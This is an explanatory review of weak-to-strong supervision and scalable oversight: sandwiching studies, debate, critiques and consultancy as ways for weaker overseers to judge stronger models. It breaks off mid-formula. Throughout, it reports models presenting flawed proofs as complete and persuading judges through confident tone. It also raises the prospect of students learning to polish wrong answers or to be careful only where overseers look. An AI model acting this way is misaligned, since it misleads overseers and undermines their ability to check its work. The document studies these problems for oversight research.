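# Weak-to-strong supervision: whether a weaker overseer's corrections change substance or only surface form

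## What a correction can change, and who counts as a weaker overseer

Weak-to-strong supervision means correcting an AI system with the judgements of a person or model less able at the task than the system. The *overseer* supplies the judgements, and the *student* is the more capable model that developers train on them. This arrangement is already common in mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a platform for testing language models on mathematics, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. Most people who read such a model's answers could not come close to that score. Yet the same tests show that language models often produce supposed proofs of false statements. Somebody has to correct these errors, and it is unclear whether a less able overseer's corrections make the work more correct or only make it look better.

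For example, suppose someone asks a capable model for the real solutions of √(x + 2) = x. The model squares both sides, gets x² − x − 2 = 0, factors this as (x − 2)(x + 1) = 0 and gives two solutions, 2 and −1. The answer is clearly written and the algebra is tidy, but −1 is wrong because it makes the left side 1 and the right side −1. Squaring keeps every solution of the original equation but can add others, and the model wrote as though it could not.

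Suppose an overseer finds this answer long-winded and asks for numbered steps and fewer words. The model returns four short lines, but the final one, "x = 2 or x = −1", is still wrong. A different overseer responds to the original answer by writing that squaring can introduce false solutions, so both candidates need checking. The model substitutes them, drops −1 and leaves the rest of its rambling text alone, which makes the answer correct while barely changing how it looks.

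The four clean lines may well be worse than the original, because a reader has less reason to doubt them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers gave people a new interface for checking AI agents' work. It had no clear effect on how often they judged the work correctly, but it raised their confidence by about half a standard deviation, and by more when they accepted a wrong output. Explanations can also mislead. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) copied a model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader with a similar weakness, which tended to reward polished structure and technical vocabulary without checking the conditions the argument depended on.

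In 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave four AI systems ten research mathematics problems with unpublished solutions and recruited about thirty expert referees to grade the results. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a problem about differential equations with random noise. The answer was presented as a complete proof, but it cited a known result as holding everywhere when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set of exceptions. That gap was exactly what made the problem difficult. They write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". All three referees rejected the answer. Better layout would not have fixed the proof, though it might have convinced more readers.

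### Telling substance from surface form

*Substance* is whether the claims are true, the steps are valid, the code works and the task was done as asked. *Surface form* covers features such as length, layout, tone and answer format. A feature is form if it could change without making the work more or less correct.

First Proof's grading rule comes close to this test. Referees could not grade a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. So a correct answer in topology got minor revisions even though one referee called it the most poorly written of the four submitted. Referees rejected a "generally lucid and readable" answer in another field because its most crucial step was missing.

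The test also works in reverse, by keeping the form fixed and breaking the substance. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model make minimal edits that left good answers fluent but wrong. One edit removes the condition from a database command, so that a line meant to delete inactive accounts deletes every account. Another changes a check so that an installation goes ahead only for users who are *not* administrators. Human annotators agreed that the edit had spoiled the answer in 92.2% of the technical samples they reviewed, but in only 59.4% of the creative-writing samples. This drop is not very surprising, since the test needs facts about what is correct and a short story has few of them.

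Some features sit on the border even in technical work.

- **Stated confidence** is form when it is only tone. "Clearly, x = −1" is no more wrong than "x = −1". But "I am 95% sure" is a claim, and it is false of a model that is right half the time when it says so. Tone has effects of its own, too: in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), AI advice raised people's confidence under every rhetorical pattern the researchers tried, including patterns that did not improve accuracy.
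- **Clarity** is form as long as a competent reader can recover the argument. The badly written topology answer used the word "admissible" throughout and never defined it. The referees could work out the intended meaning from the problem statement, and on that reading the proof was correct. Had two meanings been possible, one of them fatal, the missing definition would have been a fault of substance.
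- **Omitted caveats** depend on what the caveat does. Advice to consult a professional can usually go without making anything false. The condition in the database command cannot.

Citation errors can also be matters of form or substance. Leaving out credit for an idea is rude to the person who had it, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. If a step of the proof relies on a result that the cited paper doesn't contain, the proof has a gap. When a user asks for a particular format, using it is part of the task, so the same feature can be form in one request and substance in another.

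### How a correction reaches the model

A *correction* is any signal from the overseer about an output: a label, a choice between two answers, a marked fault, a written critique or a rewrite. Some corrections act only within a conversation, as in the example of the square root, and even these can do harm. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Being told "wrong" prompted the model to change its answer, with little regard to whether the answer needed changing.

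Other corrections alter the model itself. A language model is a very large set of numerical settings that turn a piece of text into predictions of what comes next. In *pretraining*, developers adjust those settings over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. The resulting model has learned a lot of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, but it does not readily follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In the simplest version, each example pairs an input with a target answer, called a *label*, and training adjusts the settings so that the model gives that label a higher probability. If the overseer supplies "2 and −1" as the label, training pushes the student towards that answer whether or not it solves the equation.

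Writing a good answer is often harder than choosing between two, so developers also collect *preference comparisons*, in which the overseer reads two answers and picks one. They then train a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to score answers so that the picked ones tend to score higher. A common formula sets the probability that the overseer prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that the overseer will prefer A about 88% of the time. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the student writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the main method developers used to steer language models.

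A comparison carries very little information because it records which answer the overseer preferred but not why. If an overseer prefers four tidy wrong lines to a rambling correct page, the reward model is trained on an example that favours tidiness, and nothing in the data marks the choice as a mistake.

What a weaker overseer can achieve depends on whether it must teach the model, which means giving it an ability it lacked, or only *elicit* an ability it already has. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) offers a working criterion: a system is capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention, such as a little fine-tuning or a few worked examples in the prompt, is enough to make it perform well. The boundary is a matter of degree, but some cases are clear. A model that forgot to check −1 almost certainly has the concept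 of a false root, and a nudge is enough to elicit it. In the experiments of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the spoiled technical answers when the prompt asked it to improve them but did not hint at the fault. By contrast, none of First Proof's four systems made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. If a referee had marked those attempts "wrong", there would have been no ability to elicit, or at least none that anyone could see.

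An overseer cannot teach a model what she does not know, but she may be able to elicit knowledge the model already has. Burns and colleagues hope she can. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the overseer only has to elicit it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from the same assumption, which is plausible but needs testing on each task. A related but less optimistic idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mostly changes style and pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge.

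### People, and small models in their place

"Weaker" describes a relation between one overseer and one student on one task, so a fine topologist may be a weak overseer of a proof about random noise. Experimenters have to check that the relation holds. Bowman and colleagues ran a *sandwiching* experiment, in which non-experts oversee a model more able than they are but less able than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and only at the end do experts, or an answer key standing in for them, judge the result. The researchers recruited five people for each of two question-answering tasks and left one person out of each group's results. The person left out of the group answering specialised exam questions was not a weaker overseer, because they scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and beat the model as well.

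Human experiments are also slow and expensive, which is the main reason researchers use a small model as the overseer instead. Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small model on correct answers, have it label new questions, and train a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The design works with any pair of models and doesn't require recruiting people. The experimenter also has the correct answers, or *ground truth*, and can see exactly where the larger model was right or wrong. Later work such as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also uses a weak model to simulate human supervision and a strong one to represent a future superhuman system.

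Burns and colleagues acknowledge two of the many gaps left by substituting a small model for a human overseer. First, large models learn from human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what a human overseer would say, including the errors. They have had much less training in predicting a small model's errors, so they may avoid copying the overseer's mistakes more easily in the laboratory than they will with people. Second, pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the test questions, and an ability that people have demonstrated in writing is probably easier to elicit than one that no human has.

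Both gaps would make the experiments look too hopeful. Two more gaps matter for the contrast between substance and form. A person's corrections often convey what she wants as well as what is true, while a small model from the same family as the student may have no separate wishes to convey. The task format can also hide the problem. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into two-way classification questions, and a yes-or-no answer has no layout or tone. A student in that part of their work could learn wrong answers from its overseer, but it could not learn to make them look better.

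### Three places where a correction can fail

Suppose a non-specialist rater compares two of the answers to First Proof's problem about random noise. One is the ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proof with the misquoted result, which is presented as complete. The other, from a Princeton system called Momus, is openly presented as having large gaps. The referees rejected both. The rater, who can't spot the misquotation, will quite likely prefer the answer presented as complete, and a model trained on many such choices could learn to present its answers that way. Whether corrections improve substance therefore depends on three questions.

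Skill helps an overseer notice faults, but the benefit does not rise steadily with skill. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the people most likely to accept a wrong answer with a succinct explanation were those who thought they might solve the problem given more time. People who could not solve it did better with explanations than with the bare solution. Model overseers also miss faults. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, in which only one revision had fixed the fault, it chose the fixed one just 54.6% of the time.

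The training signal may not include what the overseer noticed. A rater may see that a step is invalid but only be able to choose between A and B. The reward model can also distort the signal. *WorldPM* (2025) found that a preference model's choices followed stylistic features more closely than did the human choices it had learned from.

A correction may also change what the student does on cases the overseer could not judge. An algebraist who marks every misquoted theorem in algebra would like the student to stop misquoting theorems in probability too. The student might learn that, or it might instead learn to cite less, or to be careful only where an algebraist is likely to look. There is some reason for optimism. Students trained on weak labels often outperform the model that wrote them, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak overseer may not have to solve or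 judge a whole task to give useful criticism of it. But the algebraist cannot judge the student's work in probability, so someone else who has the right answers must check whether it improved.

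## Which faults a weaker overseer notices

Anyone can see that an answer repeats itself or ignores the requested format, but a reader has to know a theorem or look it up to see that an answer misquotes it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much this difference affects the judgements of paid annotators. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models of the time, and added reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misreporting the material in the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

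The researchers then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors and misreported material lowered it much less. A second experiment suggests that raters often didn't notice the false claims, which is a simpler explanation for the smaller effect than that they noticed the claims and didn't mind them much.

In that experiment, a hidden instruction made the models write either cautiously or with authority. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves and compared their own error counts with the crowdworkers'. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

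| Hidden instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate when answers were written with no instruction on tone, and at less than a tenth when answers were assertive. The rate the researchers found did not fall as the tone grew more confident. It may have risen, but they checked only about sixty answers per setting, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The cautious answers did contain fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and claimed less.

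The crowdworkers had the means to do better, since they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they reviewed, and the median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

First impressions also affected judgements that should have been independent of them. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make an answer's facts wrong. When people were asked to look for particular errors before giving a score, their scores followed those errors more closely. This helps somewhat, but an error that nobody notices still doesn't lower the score.

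### One wrong sentence in a good answer

An answer that is wrong throughout is easier to reject than one with a single false sentence among several true ones. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied this in *Averaging Bias*, using the human labels in four widely used collections of summaries. The usual standard counts a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence fails. A person going by general impression may pass it because two-thirds of it is right.

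To find out which rule people follow, the researchers had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human verdict on the whole summary with the lowest sentence score and with the average. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the models' judgements, and some of the differences were small. In a more direct follow-up check, an annotator reread 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, from summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unsupported.

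The summaries in these collections do not come from current models. But the original annotators did not need expertise to catch such errors, since the source document contained all the evidence. They needed to check every sentence, and people often don't, particularly when there is a lot to read. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers given long summarisation tasks passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, despite several pilots and a bonus for passing. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, also passed.

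Experts miss errors too, especially small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that put a rating four points off, but only 29% of those that put it two points off. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people checking an AI agent's log missed small errors that had a large effect on the result, much as deleting one condition from a database command would.

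Whether a reader notices a fault may also depend on the kind of fault. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas as more logically accurate than several other fallacies, while slippery-slope arguments and appeals to the majority generally got lower ratings. One plausible reason is that an appeal to the majority is visible in the wording, while spotting a false dilemma requires the reader to think of the option the argument left out.

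### Sandwiching

All these people judged finished work, but an overseer can also question the model that produced it. Testing whether this helps is awkward, because the experimenter needs the right answers and the overseer must not have them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with the result, without help from experts or from anything experts have written on the subject. Experts then check the result, and if it falls short, the researchers change the method and begin again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, which people could then use on problems that no expert can check.

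Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, and participants had five. The assistant was a chat model that participants knew to be unreliable. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

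| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat its best score on its own by about ten points on both MMLU and QuALITY. On MMLU, participants said they learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between so that the model could not just stay consistent with its last answer. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then searched the text for it.

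The two tasks differ in how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy. On QuALITY, where they could check the assistant's claims against the story, average confidence with the model was 75% and accuracy was 77%. On MMLU they had nothing to check against, and confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The researchers also pooled participants' MMLU answers, weighting them by confidence, and the group was wrong on 19% of the 84 questions where it had maximum confidence. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound confident and plausible.

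The paper also lists reasons for caution about the gains. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Overseers don't get that feedback when a system works on unsolved problems. The feedback seems to have made little difference here, as accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

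### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

The gains on MMLU might have a less encouraging source than cross-examination of the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversation transcripts and found that people who questioned the model more scored worse. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they did not consult the model at all. Data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

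Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed a simple rule of giving their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. The turn counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people ask more questions when they find a problem hard. Longer conversations would therefore be associated with wrong answers even if asking questions helped.

An example shows that the rule could produce gains of this size. Suppose an overseer faces 100 questions with four options each. She knows the answers to 40 and knows which 40 they are. Guessing on the other 60 gets her 15 more, so she scores 55 alone. The model scores 60, with 24 right among her 40 and 36 right among the other 60. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 76 without examining any of the model's claims. That is very close to the MMLU result.

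Now replace the model with one that gets 90 right, including all 40 that she knows.

| | The 40 she knows | The other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Overseer with first model | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Better model alone | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Overseer with better model | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The overseer improves the score only on questions that she knows and the model gets wrong. There were 16 of these with the first model and there are none with the better one. The better model still makes ten mistakes, all on questions where she defers to it. If she is also mistaken about three of the answers she thinks she knows, the pair scores 87, which is lower than the model would score alone.

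The rule works only if people can tell what they know, and Bowman and colleagues found that unaided participants' confidence on MMLU was fairly accurate. But it cannot explain the result on QuALITY, because the participants had not had time to read the stories and knew few of the answers. Recchia and colleagues make this point too, and they found no link between turns and accuracy on that task. Their objection therefore applies only to the MMLU half of the original experiment, and the QuALITY result still looks like people getting useful information out of a model by checking it against a text.

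An overseer can add little to a newer model's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the items, so someone who always knew which to believe could have raised the model's score from 68.9% to nearly 78%. The researchers' best method, which chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was, reached only 69.3%. One reason for the small gain is that the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People outscored the model on only one of the eight sets of questions, a test of spotting deception, and by only one question out of sixty.

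### Looking for evidence against the model

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with questions chosen so that prior knowledge would be little help. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Each had two options, and the model answered 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the full results. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, also found that when an AI outperformed people working alone,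 people working with the AI typically did worse than the AI alone.

Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. On that question, 72 of them (38%) chose the right answer, whereas random guessing would have given about 96. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model happened to support the correct answer during the conversation, so there was no error to catch. But in 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, so cross-examination sometimes works. Recchia and colleagues doubt that it will keep working, since a more capable model may be wrong without contradicting itself.

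The second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using other AI systems. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Participants with the list reached 73% accuracy and those without it reached 74%, not a significant difference. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that on average only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

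Participants stated their confidence before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and after the research. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, although their confidence rose less overall when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

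This reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a model gets 75 answers out of 100 right, and a search exposes five of the 25 wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. Someone whose search turns up nothing should raise her confidence from 75% to 79%, because 75 of the 95 remaining answers are right. But her confidence in the five exposed answers should drop to zero, so her average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall to about 63%. In the experiment, participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. Unless they had trusted the model too little to begin with, they were reading too much into a search that found nothing. Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in a later group of participants, even though they earned an extra $15 for most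 of the questions they got right.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but one would expect this pattern if reading the model's answer first moves the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the model's own score.

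Help from a model tends to improve an overseer's accuracy most when the model is right, which is when the overseer needs help least. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations, accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar effect for a fact-checking assistant, which raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right and made no difference when it was wrong.

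Recchia and colleagues caution that their null result may not extend to other settings. They tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, with non-experts working in fields where 20 minutes of reading may not teach anyone much. Expert judges, or tasks that are easier to check, might give better results. The models were OpenAI systems from 2023. Some participants in the first experiment read a single argument for each option, but none saw two models answer each other's points over several turns.

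## Whether debate and critiques help the overseer find errors

An overseer who questions a model or searches the web mostly has to think of objections herself. Researchers have also tried having a capable model supply objections to the overseer, whom they usually call the judge. The equation √(x + 2) = x, with its false solution −1, illustrates what the judge would see in each of the four main arrangements.

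In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Here the model defends the answer "2 or −1" by correctly stating that squaring both sides gives a quadratic and that both numbers solve it. In some versions the judge can ask questions, and asking what happens when −1 goes into the original equation would expose the error. Until she thinks to ask that, a fluent defence makes the wrong answer look better.

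In *debate*, two models argue for different answers over several rounds. If one defends "2 or −1" and the other defends "only 2", the second can point out that −1 fails in the original equation, which the judge can check by arithmetic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. But the first model can reply, and a judge who can't follow the argument may side with whichever model sounds more confident.

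In *critique*, a model lists the faults in an answer. The list might include the failed substitution, but it might also include unnumbered steps and a sign error that isn't there. The judge may act on the complaint about numbering because she can confirm it at a glance.

In *disagreement resolution*, two models that gave different answers look for the point they disagree on, and either may change its answer. Here they disagree about whether squaring can add solutions. If they resolve this correctly, the judge sees both models answer "only 2". But they could also agree on a wrong answer, which would probably look more trustworthy to her than if only one model had given it.

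Researchers are interested in debate and critiques mainly as a way to get better training data. For this to work, the judge's verdicts must become more accurate, and so must a student trained on them. Most experiments have tested only the judge.

### Early experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models also sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critiques will keep up with the answers as models grow.

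Early results for debate were more mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage shrank when they could read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, not from helping the judge check an argument she could already see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges had the same information as the debaters. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without help.

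Consultancy was also a weak baseline in many of these comparisons, because researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, while a debate always has someone arguing for the right answer. Later experiments often use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant defends its own answer.

Training the debaters seems to make the judge more accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalled an earlier model judge that believed the arguing model about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to debate against itself. Michael reported that debate was the only arrangement they tested in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate. But the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the result doesn't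 show whether their own answers improved.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though Carro and colleagues say this group became more confident.

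The study's headline sample of 507 people covers five experiments. The debate group's percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people at first and then 53. The rise is statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret because the group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants held a false general belief that fitted the false statement, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. A debate that only unsettled people until they guessed at random would have raised their score to about 50%. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly distinguishable from that.

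Another group read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They scored 58.4%, again not significantly better than chance. Debate seems to have moved people away from wrong beliefs, but it is less certain how often it left them with correct ones.

Participants who were more confident were more often right. Of those who had read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When several people's verdicts were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy.

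The second half of the paper's title is too strong, and the abstract's description of the model results as mixed is fairer. Three model judges improved significantly, each in one of the settings the researchers tried. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4% with no special instructions. GPT-4o went from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% when the prompt gave them a true or false starting belief. Other judges got worse. The small Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

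The comparison between people and models is also uneven. The larger models already answered most questions correctly when they had no assigned belief, so they had little room to improve. A judge assigned a false belief may have kept it only because it was following its instructions, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge.

### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge more accurately label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, which is closer to what training needs. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. Programs could check every answer, so the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

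In their consultancy, the judge read the answer and its author's defence of it. In their debate, the judge also read comments from a critic, which was the same strong model in a different role and was free to agree with the answer. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

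| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

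With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the student to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

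In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection as though it were testimony, instead of checking it. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent, these five pairs don't show which one matters more.

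Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. In the three successful pairs, the judges checked the critic's objections, but their scores were within three points of the critic's own, about where they would have been if the judges had copied its verdict. That works well if the critic is trying to be right, and these critics had not been trained to win. Elasky and colleagues did not train a student on the labels, and they warn that better labels do not guarantee a better student.

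### When the models agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge who can't tell which debater is right does better when the debaters try to settle the matter between themselves. It used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, exactly one of them right. In debate, both models had to defend their original answers. In disagreement resolution, each model identified the point in dispute, stated its confidence, and kept its answer or adopted the other one, for up to five turns. Two much weaker models served as judges.

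| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two strong models, alone | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. These judges did no better than that with debate, and they scored higher when the strong models made their cases separately. Disagreement resolution raised the score, but probably not by helping the judge find errors. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini as judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% is therefore essentially the rate at which the two models agreed on the right answer.

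The models also talked each other out of correct answers. Of GPT-4o's recorded answer changes, 50% went from wrong to right and 36% from right to wrong. Trusting the better model throughout would have done slightly better than the whole procedure, but a judge would need to know in advance which model was better.

Jiang and colleagues varied the judge while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did the arguing. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These are differences from debate, not from the judge working alone. They arise because a judge who always accepts the agreed answer gets about the same score regardless of ability, while a better judge can benefit more from a debate. Disagreement resolution also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues say it offers no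 more protection than debate if one of them is not.

### Which checks count as evidence

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a dialogue would justify accepting an answer without this kind of trust. They use the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Their central condition is that a check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model writes. A clarifying question may help the judge decide where to look next, but a good reply to it doesn't count as evidence.

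Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the judge carries it out properly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out properly. The worst case is that every check she botches comes out as a pass. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

and passes n checks in a row with probability at most that number to the power n. If the model always gives adequate replies, a true claim passes all n with probability at least cⁿ.

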